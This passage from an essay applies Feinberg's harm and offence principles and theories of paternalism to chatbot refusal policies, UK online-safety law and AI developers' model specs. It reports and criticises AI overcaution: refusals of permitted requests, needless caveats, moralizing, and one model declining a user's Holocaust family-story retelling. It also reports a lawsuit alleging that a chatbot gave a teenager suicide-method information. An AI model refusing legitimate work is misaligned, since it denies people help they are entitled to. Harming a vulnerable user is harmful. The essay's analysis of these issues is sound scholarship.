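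Section 127(1) doesn't require an offended recipient. In *DPP v Collins* (2006), which concerned racist telephone messages to a member of Parliament, the House of Lords held that the crime was complete as soon as the sender sent the message. In 2022, a court convicted one serving and one former London police officer under this section for messages in a private WhatsApp group. On Feinberg's balance, the group members' willingness would have counted heavily against a conviction.

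The Law Commission's *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021) recommended replacing these provisions. The Commission, an independent body that proposes legal reforms for England and Wales, found that the old offenses were too broad in some situations and too narrow in others. Consensual sexting between adults could count as "indecent", and a man had faced prosecution for joking on Twitter about blowing up an airport. Yet the offenses might not cover a message that looked harmless to outsiders but exploited the recipient's vulnerability.

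Under the proposed offense, prosecutors would have had to prove three things:

1. The message was likely to cause harm to someone likely to encounter it.
2. The sender intended to cause such harm.
3. The sender had no reasonable excuse.

The Commission defined harm as psychological harm "amounting at least to serious distress". Courts would have had to consider the context, the characteristics of the likely audience, and whether the message was meant as a contribution to a matter of public interest. The maximum penalty was two years in prison. An earlier draft required only that the sender be aware of a risk of harm. After a public consultation, the Commission changed this to an intention to cause harm.

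The Commission stated that the new crime would not cover messages that are merely offensive. But serious distress is an unpleasant mental state, and Feinberg used "offense" for many such states. He counted distress as harm only if it also set back an interest. Simester and von Hirsch likewise hold that psychological harm is more than feeling affronted. To some extent, then, the Commission had classified severe offense as harm.

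The Commission called psychological harm the "common denominator" of online abuse and cited a study in which 94.1 percent of reactions to cyber-harassment included distress and 80.9 percent included fear. These figures describe reactions to harassment, so they don't show that every message causing serious distress is harmful.

The change was substantive, however. The old test depended mainly on what a message contained, while the new one also required a likely audience, a hostile intention and no good excuse. These requirements resemble Feinberg's questions about who is exposed, what the motive is and whether the speech has social value. The Commission said, for example, that a private joke in very bad taste between friends would be lawful unless it was likely to harm someone likely to encounter it.

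Critics still thought the proposal threatened free speech. The Free Speech Union's *The Law Commission's Proposals* urged the government to repeal the two old provisions and drop the harm-based offense, or at least amend it heavily. A satirist who mocks a religion may intend to distress believers and succeed. The satirist's freedom would then depend on whether a court accepted public interest as an excuse.

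The government put the offense into its Online Safety Bill, then removed it in late 2022. Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Bill* reports that ministers wanted to avoid unduly criminalizing content that some people may find offensive. But the government decided to keep parts of the two older laws, according to Mishcon de Reya, another law firm. The Online Safety Act 2023 created separate offenses for threats, knowingly false and harmful messages, cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm, but left the "grossly offensive" provisions in force.

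Parliament therefore rejected a crime based on serious distress because it might punish people for causing offense, but kept one that explicitly covers gross offense. Global Partners Digital (2022) argued that the rejected crime, though imperfect, was narrower than section 127. It quoted that section's wording about causing "annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety", which Parliament repealed for England and Wales. Its conclusion applies more clearly to the surviving part on gross offense, under which prosecutors need not prove that anyone was likely to suffer distress or that the sender wanted to cause it.

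A developer who renames a category from "offensive content" to "content causing psychological harm" could make the same mistake as the Commission. The new name sounds more serious, but the category will cover much the same requests unless the developer also defines it by who is likely to read the text and why the user wants it.

### One poem, three audiences

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a filthy comic poem about the Last Supper. He might read it alone, email it to his devout aunt on the morning of her husband's funeral, or publish it on a comedy website under a title that makes its subject clear. Feinberg's balancing test gives different results in these cases, even though the poem is the same.

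| | Kept in the chat | Emailed to the aunt | Published on the comedy site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to take offense? | No reader | One person, intensely | Some believers |
| Can they avoid it? | There is nobody to protect | Not before opening the email | Yes, by not clicking |
| Did they choose to read it? | Yes | No | Yes, in most cases |
| What is the motive? | Amusement | Spite | Amusement or satire |
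| Is there a less offensive way to do it? | Hardly | Yes, by leaving her out of it | Hardly |
| Which way does the balance go? | Strongly for the poem | Against sending it | For publishing it |

In the private chat, the only reader asked for the poem, so the chat is like Feinberg's closed book. The remaining objection comes from people who dislike knowing that such poems exist. Simester and von Hirsch would go further and say there is no offense to weigh, because in their view offensive conduct needs an audience. Even if the poem is worthless, nothing would justify banning it.

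The email is cruel, and the aunt has a real grievance because her nephew wronged her as well as upsetting her. Still, one email that she can delete probably doesn't justify a criminal penalty. But a chatbot has good reason to refuse to write the poem if he explains his plan, since it would then be helping him wrong a particular person. If he doesn't explain, refusing would mean assuming a rare and spiteful use of a poem that most people would want for a laugh.

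Publishing the poem reaches far more people, but most of them can easily avoid it, and mocking religion has long been part of public debate. The result would be different if the poem were on a billboard opposite a church, where worshippers would have to pass it every week. Even then, the case for moving the billboard is stronger than the case for suppressing the poem.

Feinberg's principle supports one restriction on chatbots. If someone asks for a lasagna recipe and the reply includes an obscene joke, that person is an unwilling audience, and the joke has little value in that setting. Developers can reasonably train a model not to produce obscene material unprompted, while still letting it write the joke for someone who asks.

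## When does protecting users from themselves become paternalism?

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagined a man about to walk onto a bridge that an official knows is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is only risky and there is time to talk, the official should warn him and let him decide. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think.

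Many harm categories protect only the person asking. Refusing to discuss someone's pension or medication is more like stopping them from acting than warning them of a risk, so it needs the same kind of justification as stopping them would.

### What makes a choice voluntary

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin uses the example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge to explain the difference between soft and hard paternalism. Suppose the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway.

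In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. He wrote that the life a reckless person endangers "is after all his life", so the state may step in only when the choice isn't voluntary enough. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (Arneson, 2005) lists what can make a choice less voluntary: coercion, a mistake about an important fact, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, bad reasoning, or too little thought. Feinberg also limits this protection from interference to competent adults.

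Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to fast for five days. She may be a 13-year-old girl. She may have diabetes and wrongly believe that drinking plenty of water makes a long fast safe. A boyfriend may be pressing her to lose weight, or an eating disorder may be distorting her judgment. If she is an adult and none of this is true, the decision is hers, even if her doctor would advise against it.

How voluntary a choice must be depends on how bad and how permanent the result could be. Someone can buy a lottery ticket on a whim, but staking a house on one bet calls for much more thought. On Feinberg's view, however, later regret doesn't count against a choice. Arneson gives the example of young adults who take up smoking although they know that older smokers tend to regret it.

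Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. We may restrain a man who jumps from a window because he thinks he will float, but restraining one who jumps because he values spontaneity is harder to justify. A chatbot should likewise correct a user who believes a stock can't fall, but there is no mistake to correct if the user knows the odds, can afford the loss and enjoys the thrill.

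Some philosophers defend hard paternalism. Arneson calls an absolute ban on it "fanaticism", because a trivial interference can sometimes prevent an enormous loss. Having to wear a seat belt takes away very little of a driver's control over her life, unlike living under a theocracy, which takes away nearly all of it. According to Pope's *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (2002), Feinberg himself conceded by the end of his fourth volume that paternalistic reasons carry some weight, though rarely enough to override a person's choice.

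Pope would allow hard paternalism only when it meets seven conditions. These include strong evidence, a significant harm to prevent, a high chance of success and no morally better, less restrictive alternative. A blanket refusal to discuss retirement savings would probably fail the last condition, because a warning restricts the user less and often works as well. Even someone who sides with the hard paternalists against Feinberg could therefore reject a category like that.

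### Withholding information for someone's own good

Dworkin suggests that we treat someone paternalistically when we interfere with their liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because we believe it will benefit them. Interference includes withholding information they have a right to, as when a doctor hides a diagnosis from a patient.

It is debatable whether a chatbot's refusal meets the first condition. A patient has a right to her own diagnosis, but it isn't obvious that anyone has a right to a particular company's views on mortgages, and a user who is refused can ask elsewhere. On a strict reading, some protective refusals are therefore unhelpful rather than paternalistic. They become harder to excuse if every leading chatbot has learned the same harm category, because asking elsewhere won't help much.

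Withholding information also fits badly with the aims of soft paternalism. Suppose a man asks whether he can take a party drug with his antidepressant, and the chatbot refuses to discuss illegal drugs. He may take both anyway, knowing less about the danger than if the chatbot had answered. The refusal leaves him with the same kind of ignorance that would justify intervening in the bridge example.

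An incomplete answer can be worse than an open refusal. Dworkin points out that a lie can make an option harder to pursue without the person realizing it. A man whose chatbot refuses to discuss the two drugs knows he still needs to ask a pharmacist. If it instead gives him friendly advice about staying hydrated and omits the interaction, he may think he has heard everything important. Developers who replace refusals with partial answers therefore need to make clear that something is missing.

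Mill thought that people must be free to advise others to do anything those others are free to do. He hesitated only over advisers who profit from encouraging a vice, such as the owner of a gambling house. A brokerage that earns a commission on every trade has a similar conflict of interest when its chatbot advises customers, but the provider of a general-purpose chatbot usually has none when the chatbot explains index funds.

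### Britain's "legal but harmful" provision

British lawmakers faced the same problem when they tried to protect adults from lawful content online. The bill that became the Online Safety Act 2023 originally gave the largest platforms duties concerning such content, separate from the proposed crime of causing serious distress. The draft covered content with a material risk of significant "physical or psychological impact on an adult of ordinary sensibilities", according to the media law blog Inforrm (2021).

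This test concerned the effect on people, not whether they took offense. According to Carnegie UK's *Online Safety Bill and the "harmful but legal" debate*, "hurt feelings" would have fallen below the threshold in a later version of the bill. That version required platforms to summarize the risks to adults in their terms of service and to tell Ofcom, the regulator, about harmful content that wasn't yet on the official list. These reports could help Ofcom research whether to propose adding it. The list could therefore grow, but a new category would have had to go through a formal procedure first.

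Damian Collins (2022), then the minister handling the bill, told the House of Commons that it did not require platforms to delete lawful posts. Many people believed it did, and Collins said the phrase "legal but harmful" had caused confusion. Opponents feared that companies would delete the posts anyway. Michelle Donelan (2023), the culture secretary, said she shared the concern that the provision would encourage companies to remove speech that is "perfectly legal to say on our streets".

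The government dropped the provision for adults in November 2022 but kept the protections for children. In its place, ministers proposed a "triple shield" that would require platforms to remove illegal content, enforce their own terms of service, and give adults tools to limit their exposure to certain lawful content, such as posts that promote self-harm or eating disorders. In *2022 Statement on the Online Safety Bill*, Donelan (2022) presented this as giving control to individuals instead of "anonymous committees in Silicon Valley".

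Carnegie UK objected that the new version replaced a continuing assessment of risks with a fixed list, and that users had to switch the filters on themselves. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be unable to do that. Carnegie UK quoted Julie Bentley, chief executive of the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans, who said that people in a vulnerable state "are not able to make those safe choices for themselves". This is a soft paternalist's argument. Turning the filters on by default would address it, and an adult who is thinking clearly could still easily switch them off.

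Most critics of the original provision worried about speakers, but Kalliris (2024), in *Online harm, free speech, and the ‘legal but harmful’ debate*, argues that it would have wronged listeners more. A speaker banned from one platform can usually find another. Listeners already have too much to sort through, and they often won't know that something is missing. When Twitter banned Donald Trump, for example, he could still express his views, but the site's users lost one source of information about how to vote.

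Kalliris also objects to letting companies decide what is too harmful for adults to read. A government that restricts people for their own good can at least claim to be acting for their welfare, whereas a company has its own interests to protect. Kalliris would still allow the removal of lawful content if it were likely to cause severe psychological harm to the vast majority of users and the process were transparent enough for users to look elsewhere.

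A person asking a chatbot for information is in the listener's position. If the chatbot refuses to explain the arguments against a vaccine, Kalliris's argument applies, because the user is trying to make up her own mind and the company has decided what she may consider. A defense of authors' rights does little for her, since the refusal doesn't silence any author. The case for refusing is stronger if she wants 500 fake testimonials from injured patients, because those would mislead other people.

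### Advice and self-harm in published taxonomies

CatQA divides its category for tailored financial advice into personal investment, retirement planning, tax planning, real estate and debt management. In one of the harmful prompts Park and colleagues used for this category, a person asks for a plan to put all their savings into one meme stock "for a sure win". The harmless counterpart is a request for an overview of why diversification reduces risk.

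The words "sure win" suggest that the user is mistaken about a fact, and the best response is to correct the mistake. A refusal would leave the user as confident as before. The harmless prompt is also general, while the category covers advice tailored to one person, and people often need tailored advice. An essay on diversification would do little to help a widow who has $40,000 in savings and a credit card debt at 25 percent interest.

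Medical and legal advice also appear in harm taxonomies. *C-ΔΘ*, for example, used a dataset that lists them as "health consultation" and "legal opinion." Both categories combine risks to the user and to others with the developer's fear of liability.

| Category | Risk to the user | Risk to others | What the developer may fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | Lost savings or a tax penalty | A family that depends on the money; victims of a fraud | Claims over losses, licensing rules |
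| Medical advice | A wrong dose or delayed treatment | A child or patient in the user's care | Injury claims, rules on practicing medicine |
| Legal advice | A missed deadline or a lost case | An opponent, if the user wants to hide evidence | Claims over bad advice, rules on practicing law |
| Self-harm | Injury or death | Readers of material that encourages it | Lawsuits over a death |

Risk to other people can justify a restriction without paternalism. A mother who asks about a drug dose for her baby is deciding for someone who can't consent, so a chatbot has reason to be more careful than if she were asking for herself. Even so, giving the correct dose usually does more good than refusing. An ordinary fraud category already covers requests for help cheating investors.

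Fear of liability is a reason for a company to limit what it offers, just as a pharmacist may decline to give tax advice. But it isn't a harm in Feinberg's sense, and if it is recorded as one, a developer who reuses the category may never learn that the original reason was legal caution. The model may also learn to treat a question about a pension as wrong to ask. A plain statement that the product doesn't give personal tax advice would be more honest. Sangfor's gambling category also needs to separate cheats from ordinary gamblers.

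Feinberg's standard for a voluntary choice is highest for self-harm because the possible loss is permanent. But worried friends, novelists and people in recovery also raise the subject. Some requests could also harm other people. One of Park and colleagues' harmful prompts is for a caption that romanticizes self-harm as a way of coping. Captions are normally written for others, and some readers may be at risk, so a chatbot can refuse that request without appealing to paternalism.

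### Children and people in crisis

Mill made exceptions for children and people in crisis in his bridge example, and both groups use chatbots in large numbers. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so this was more than a million people.

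In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, but it had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Other lawsuits concern adults who reported delusions and emotional trauma after long exchanges with ChatGPT. Such claims don't prove that a chatbot caused the harm, but they make it hard to assume that every user is a calm adult who can weigh an answer and end the conversation.

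Protecting suicidal users can be compatible with respecting their autonomy. Dworkin describes an argument that people who know they could become depressed would agree in advance to short-term measures to prevent suicide. A person who is suicidal tonight may want very different things a week later. Refusing to provide a method during that time may keep the choice open, and it limits the person far less than a permanent restriction would.

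Companies and lawmakers responded quickly. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began estimating users' ages in January 2026, and Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to regularly remind known minors that they are talking to an AI. According to Westminster Brief's *Digital Safety* (2026), British ministers announced plans in June 2026 for new safety measures on children's phones, though these were a response to dangers such as grooming and sextortion.

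The case for leaving adults alone comes mostly from advocates. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free speech group, opposes the lawsuits over adults' distress. Its *The case for treating adults as adults* argues that if the lawsuits succeed, developers will have to remove anything that could trigger their most vulnerable users, which would mean treating everyone "as if they are on suicide watch". FIRE points out that American courts have long refused to hold musicians and broadcasters liable for the psychological effects of their work on people who chose to listen or watch.

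That comparison is only partly convincing. A rapper knows nothing about any particular listener, but a chatbot replies to one person, who may have just written that he wants to die. FIRE's argument is much stronger when the user has given no sign of distress, as when a historian asks about suicide in ancient Rome.

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against banning chatbots. She cites 30 users of the companion chatbot Replika who said it had stopped them from attempting suicide, and notes that many people can't afford a therapist. These reports came from a survey of about 1,000 students with no comparison group, and she acknowledges that they are anecdotes. Still, they are a reason to consider the harm of cutting off a lonely person mid-conversation.

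As introduced in October 2025, Senator Josh Hawley's bill would have banned AI companions for minors and required chatbot companies to check users' ages. That is narrower than the ban on AI chatbots that Huddleston describes. She and FIRE argue mainly against laws and lawsuits, so a company could accept everything they say and still choose to add a crisis line's number to a reply.

In practice, it is hard to tell who needs protection. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of users who show signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. If 0.15 percent of users show such signs, only about one in eight flagged users will be among them. A kind question or a helpline number would do little harm to the other seven, but refusing to discuss a sad novel with them or alerting the police would do much more. The response should therefore be milder when the evidence of a crisis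 is weaker.

Age checks also burden adults, who must prove their age or accept a child's version of the product. Mill made a similar complaint about requiring a doctor's certificate to buy poison. He said this would make it "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain poison for legitimate uses. An age check is easier to justify for sexual role-play or an AI companion than for help with a tax form.

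### Between answering and refusing

Mill proposed milder measures for poisons than a ban. He accepted warning labels, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the substance is dangerous. He also thought the law could require the seller to ask what the buyer wanted it for and record the answer. He wanted this rule to make it harder to poison other people undetected, but a similar question can help a chatbot find out whether the user is in danger.

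A warning is appropriate when someone may not know a relevant fact. If a man wants to buy a single meme stock, a chatbot can help him compare brokers and also tell him that he could lose everything. In Dworkin's view, a warning label on a cigarette pack doesn't interfere with a smoker's liberty at all.

Kalliris is less comfortable with warnings. Hiding a post behind a warning works partly through inertia, since many people will never click through, and Kalliris would prefer to give users substantive information and time to reflect. "This drug can make your antidepressant dangerous within hours" would meet that standard, if it is true, but "this topic may be sensitive" would not.

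Asking about a user's circumstances is the closest a chatbot can come to stopping the man at the bridge until someone finds an interpreter. It could ask the woman who wants to fast how old she is and whether she has diabetes, is pregnant or has had an eating disorder. She might lie, and a long questionnaire before every recipe would be excessive. But two or three questions are a small burden before a five-day fast, and her answers could completely change the advice.

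A referral is most useful when it comes with an answer. A tenant facing eviction on Friday needs to know that there may be a deadline for responding to the court, as well as where to find free legal help. Telling them only to consult a lawyer is effectively a refusal to answer. When someone seems to be in immediate danger of harming themselves, a chatbot should withhold information about methods but keep talking, ask directly about suicide, and give a crisis line number.

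Crude measurements of refusal can discourage replies that help the user but include a warning. Park and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of ten phrases, one of which was "advise against". By that rule, a chatbot that explained how to buy the meme stock but advised against putting in all the money would be counted as refusing. Their study was about how models represent harm, so the rule did little damage there. But a developer who used the same rule to reduce over-refusal would train the model to leave out warnings.

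## Do limits on state power apply to a company's model?

A chatbot's refusal carries no criminal penalty, so a developer could agree with Feinberg about harm, offense and paternalism and still argue that none of it limits what a private company's model may decline to write.

### The case for letting a company refuse

Feinberg asked when the state may use the criminal law, because punishment takes away people's freedom, money and reputation. Someone whose chatbot refuses to write a dirty limerick loses none of these, and can write it themselves or try another chatbot. In the 2025 audit by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4 refused none of the 64 contrarian prompts.

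The developer has liberty too. A printer may refuse a pamphlet she finds repulsive, and a ghostwriter may refuse to work for a politician he despises. American law strongly protects such choices. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't compel a web designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority treated a platform's selection of posts as expression protected by the First Amendment. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are anyone's speech.

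The harm principle also favors the company. Nobody has a right to a stranger's help with a limerick, so withholding that help isn't a harm in Feinberg's sense. A law that forced the company to write the limerick would restrict its liberty without preventing harm to anyone.

### Social pressure and conscience

In *On Liberty*, Mill applied the same principle to the law and to "the moral coercion of public opinion". He thought social tyranny could be worse than many kinds of political oppression because "it leaves fewer means of escape". A company whose chatbot treats a lawful opinion as shameful in millions of conversations exerts some of this pressure.

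But Mill also left people free to avoid someone whose conduct they dislike, as long as they don't "parade the avoidance". They may deny him "optional good offices", or favors nobody owes him, except those that would help him improve. By this standard, a chatbot may briefly decline to write the limerick, but adding a paragraph about respect would parade the refusal. The exception for improvement suggests that a company has more freedom to turn down a crude poem than to withhold the arguments against a vaccine from someone deciding whether to get it. Mill was thinking of people and their acquaintances, though, so applying his view to a company with hundreds of millions of users is an inference.

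A company's claim that it refuses requests because it finds them repugnant is weaker when a machine writes the list of harms. A printer who refuses a pamphlet has read it and dislikes it. In *Data Advisor*, however, a language model proposed the category "Moral Dilemma Inducing" and the system turned it into training data without any employee having to find moral dilemmas repugnant. Unless the company reviews and endorses such a category, it can defend the refusal as a business decision but not as a matter of conscience.

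### How easily users can go elsewhere

OpenAI relies partly on competition to keep restrictions in check. Its *Model Spec* (October 2025), the public rulebook for its models, gives broad latitude to developers who build on them. The company trusts that overly restrictive developers "will be less competitive in an open market".

For now, the audits support this argument, because models differ widely in what they refuse. Suppose three chatbots each refuse 17 percent of contrarian requests, the average in the audit by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. If their refusals are unrelated, all three will refuse only about 0.5 percent of the requests. If they learned from the same list of harms, they might refuse the same requests, and the share refused by all three could reach 17 percent. A doubtful category therefore does more damage once other developers copy the dataset that contains it.

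Competition also does little for users who get a weakened answer without being told, or who can't choose their chatbot. Employees and schoolchildren often have to use whatever tool their employer or school has bought.

Restrictions in a base model reach further, because they affect every product that other companies build on it. Anthropic alone had more than 300,000 business customers by September 2025, according to a news report that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues cite. A business can add a filter to the model, but it usually can't remove refusals that the model has already learned. If the model refuses a share b of acceptable requests and the filter blocks a share f of the rest, the share that gets an answer is

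(1 − b)(1 − f)

With b at 5 percent and f at 3 percent, users get answers to about 92 percent of acceptable requests. Removing the filter raises this to 95 percent, the most that any change to the filter can achieve. A business with the necessary skills could retrain a model with downloadable weights, as Phan and colleagues did to reduce political refusals, but most customers of a closed model have to accept its refusals.

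The same version of the Model Spec compares the future role of AI to "basic internet infrastructure", and OpenAI gives this as its reason for having few fixed rules. This is a good argument against treating a developer like a small printer. A town with 40 printers can tolerate a fussy one, but people expect a telephone company to connect calls that its managers would find distasteful. No chatbot is as hard to avoid as a telephone network yet, but the closer one comes, the better its developer's reasons for a restriction need to be.

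### What the UN principles ask of companies

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should "avoid infringing on the human rights of others" and address any damage they are involved in. The principles are not legally binding, but according to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Google, Anthropic and Meta have publicly committed to aligning with human rights law.

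Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues apply these principles to speech using Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which permits a government to restrict expression only under a clear law, for a legitimate aim, and by necessary and proportionate means. For a company, they accept a detailed public policy in place of a law.

They acknowledge that it is uncertain how far these standards apply to chatbots, whose conversations are usually private. They also accept strict controls on specialized products, such as customer service bots, because people don't use them to explore ideas. A right to seek information without state interference also doesn't obviously include a right to have a company write a limerick.

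The UN standard is also looser than Feinberg's in one respect, because Article 19 includes public morals among the legitimate aims. A legal moralist could therefore use it to defend a category that Feinberg would reject. The standard is most useful because it requires a company to explain what each restriction is for and why nothing milder would work. Irene Khan, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, has argued that basing rules on human rights standards also helps companies resist governments that want legitimate speech removed. This could matter for chatbots, since the Oversight Board found that they refuse criticism of repressive governments more often than criticism of other governments.

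### What survives if the principles only guide design

If the harm and offense principles are only guidance, they give users no legal claim to an answer. A religious publisher may sell a chatbot that never swears, and a company that makes a children's reading app may have it avoid the topic of sex. Neither company has to show that swearing or discussing sex harms anyone.

Other conclusions still apply to a company because they don't depend on coercion. A joke that sets back nobody's interests isn't a harm, no matter who declines to write it, so a company that doesn't want its model to write one should record the rule as house style. The model can then say "This app doesn't do adult humor," which is true and doesn't accuse the user of anything. If it says "I can't help with harmful content" instead, it implies that the user's request is harmful, and the company should be able to defend that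 claim.

The case against paternalism is weaker for a company than for a state, but it still applies. A company whose model won't discuss fasting isn't imprisoning anyone, but it is acting on a judgment about what is good for someone it knows little about. An adult who understands the risks usually knows more about her own circumstances than the people who wrote the category.

A restriction should also need more justification the more people it affects and the harder it is for them to escape. A general-purpose base model should therefore have the fewest restrictions. A product for a particular audience can add to them, and an individual user can add almost any.

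### The rules developers have set themselves

OpenAI has published the most detailed rules on these questions. In February 2025, it adopted the principle that no idea is "inherently off limits for discussion", while still barring detailed instructions for building a bomb. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules in that version of the spec, including one against hateful content directed at protected groups. Developers could change a separate rule against giving "regulated advice". Making this rule adjustable is better than putting it in a list of harms, because a licensed financial firm could then switch it off.

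The Model Spec sorts rules by who can override them. In the October 2025 version, most of the fixed "root" rules concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the order in which the model ranks instructions. These rules mainly protect other people, but the one about breaking the law could bring in restrictions based on offense or moralism wherever lawmakers have banned something on those grounds.

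Most other rules are defaults. OpenAI puts as many of them as possible at the weakest level, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing without having to mention it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples that fit Feinberg's view of offense and adult choice well. If a user asks for a roast, the model should generally insult them despite its default against abuse. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one, and it breaks the rules if it first demands an ethical justification. OpenAI explains that training models to obey only instructions it considers good for society would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

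The company also has its own interests to protect. One goal in the October 2025 version is to shield OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". That is a business reason, like the fear of liability behind some advice categories, and it doesn't make a request harmful in Feinberg's sense.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around a set of core values on October 29, 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most rules are still defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

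Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what a user "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it, but the decision remains theirs. This is close to Mill's advice to warn the man at the risky bridge and then let him cross. Mowshowitz considers the new rules similar to the old ones in practice, and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with hard cases.

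OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from those of adults. Mill's exception for children supports treating them separately.

The character of Anthropic's rules has changed more. Its 2023 constitution, a list of principles for choosing between replies, included one that treated harm and offense as interchangeable, favoring the reply a non-Western audience was least likely to find harmful or offensive. The much longer constitution of January 2026 warns Claude against refusing reasonable requests by citing unlikely harms, adding needless caveats, and moralizing when nobody asked. It generally favors the user's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the user. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action.

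Google and xAI had much shorter rules when Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected them in May and June 2025. Google told users not to engage in "sexually explicit, violent, hateful, or harmful activities", with exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. That rule covers sexually explicit material even when nobody sees it unwillingly. xAI had no policy on hate speech. Its terms warned users that if they chose certain features or wrote suggestively, the service might reply with "coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations, or violence". Warning people and letting them choose is close to how Feinberg would treat offense, though it doesn't protect third parties whom a reply might harm.

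These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from what the models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new rules. Its move to safe completions in August 2025 changed how its models respond to requests near the boundaries those rules set.

### What a review of usage policies found

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also reviewed eight companies' usage policies, which govern what customers may do with a model. They asked whether each hate speech policy identifies the groups it protects, the reason for the restriction, the kinds of content it covers, and any exempt users, such as journalists.

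Only Mistral AI, a French company, gave a closed list of protected characteristics, but its terms of service contradicted this by ending a similar list with "etc." None of the seven companies with a hate speech policy gave a clear reason for it or exempted particular users. Four companies gave some definition of disinformation, but none specified the harm that would justify all of its restrictions.

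Anthropic's policy prohibited promoting discriminatory practices or behaviors on the basis of race, religion, sexual orientation, several other named attributes or "any other identifying trait". The last phrase could cover landlords, vegans or supporters of a football club. Because the clause was limited to promoting discrimination, it would allow a joke about vegans but might prohibit a plan to refuse them jobs. DeepSeek openly bans "offensive" or "vulgar" content, with no such limit.

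Open-ended phrases become riskier when a model has to interpret them. A human moderator might never think to apply a hate speech rule to vegans, but a pipeline prompted to list every group the rule protects would probably include them eventually, and could then generate hundreds of requests about them. This is an inference, since the review examined policies, not training data.

The written policies were also a poor guide to what the models refused. Anthropic's policies scored 7 of 16 points, the second-highest score, but its model refused 27 percent of the audit's prompts. Mistral scored 4 and its model refused 5 percent. xAI scored highest, with 11, largely because it restricted so little. The score therefore measures speakers' freedom and can't show whether a company protects people from real harms.

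### Contradictions in a detailed rulebook

More detailed rules don't necessarily settle what a model should do. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts by generating requests that set two values against each other. For example, they set responsible creativity against moral instruction by requesting an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson.

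The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and sampled 150,000 pairs. Language models turned these pairs into more than 410,000 requests, many of them reworded to favor one side. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered them. For each request, another model scored every reply from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each of the two values. The measure of disagreement was

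D = max(SD₁, SD₂)

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. In more than 70,000 cases, most of the models diverged substantially.

Zhang and colleagues then checked the replies of five OpenAI models against the version of the Model Spec in force at the time. Three models judged each reply, and the majority verdict counted. In a random sample of requests, the judges found that all five replies violated the spec 1.1 percent of the time. For requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1 percent. If five different replies all break the rules, the rules may be contradictory. These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to create conflicts.

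In one case, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers think the refusals contradict the rules about presenting any point of view and keeping no topic off limits, and they compare the essay to the tobacco business plan. The comparison is imperfect because smokers mostly risk their own health, though secondhand smoke affects others, while a misleading vaccine essay could lead parents to make a bad decision for a child. Still, the user might have wanted the essay for a debating club, and the rules as written didn't explain why the two requests should be treated differently.

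The judges often disagreed about what the rules meant. Any two reached the same verdict 68 to 77 percent of the time, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. In one dispute, a user wanted to retell her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model declined on the grounds that the story deserved respect. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the refusal served the user's best interests, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged that it broke the rules because she was entitled to rework her own family's story.

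On Feinberg's view, Claude had the better argument, because some readers might find the retelling tasteless but it would not wrong any of them. The study's models are from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI has since revised the rules, but the disagreement is still a warning for any pipeline in which a model judge decides whether a new category fits a written policy.

### Operators, users and regulators

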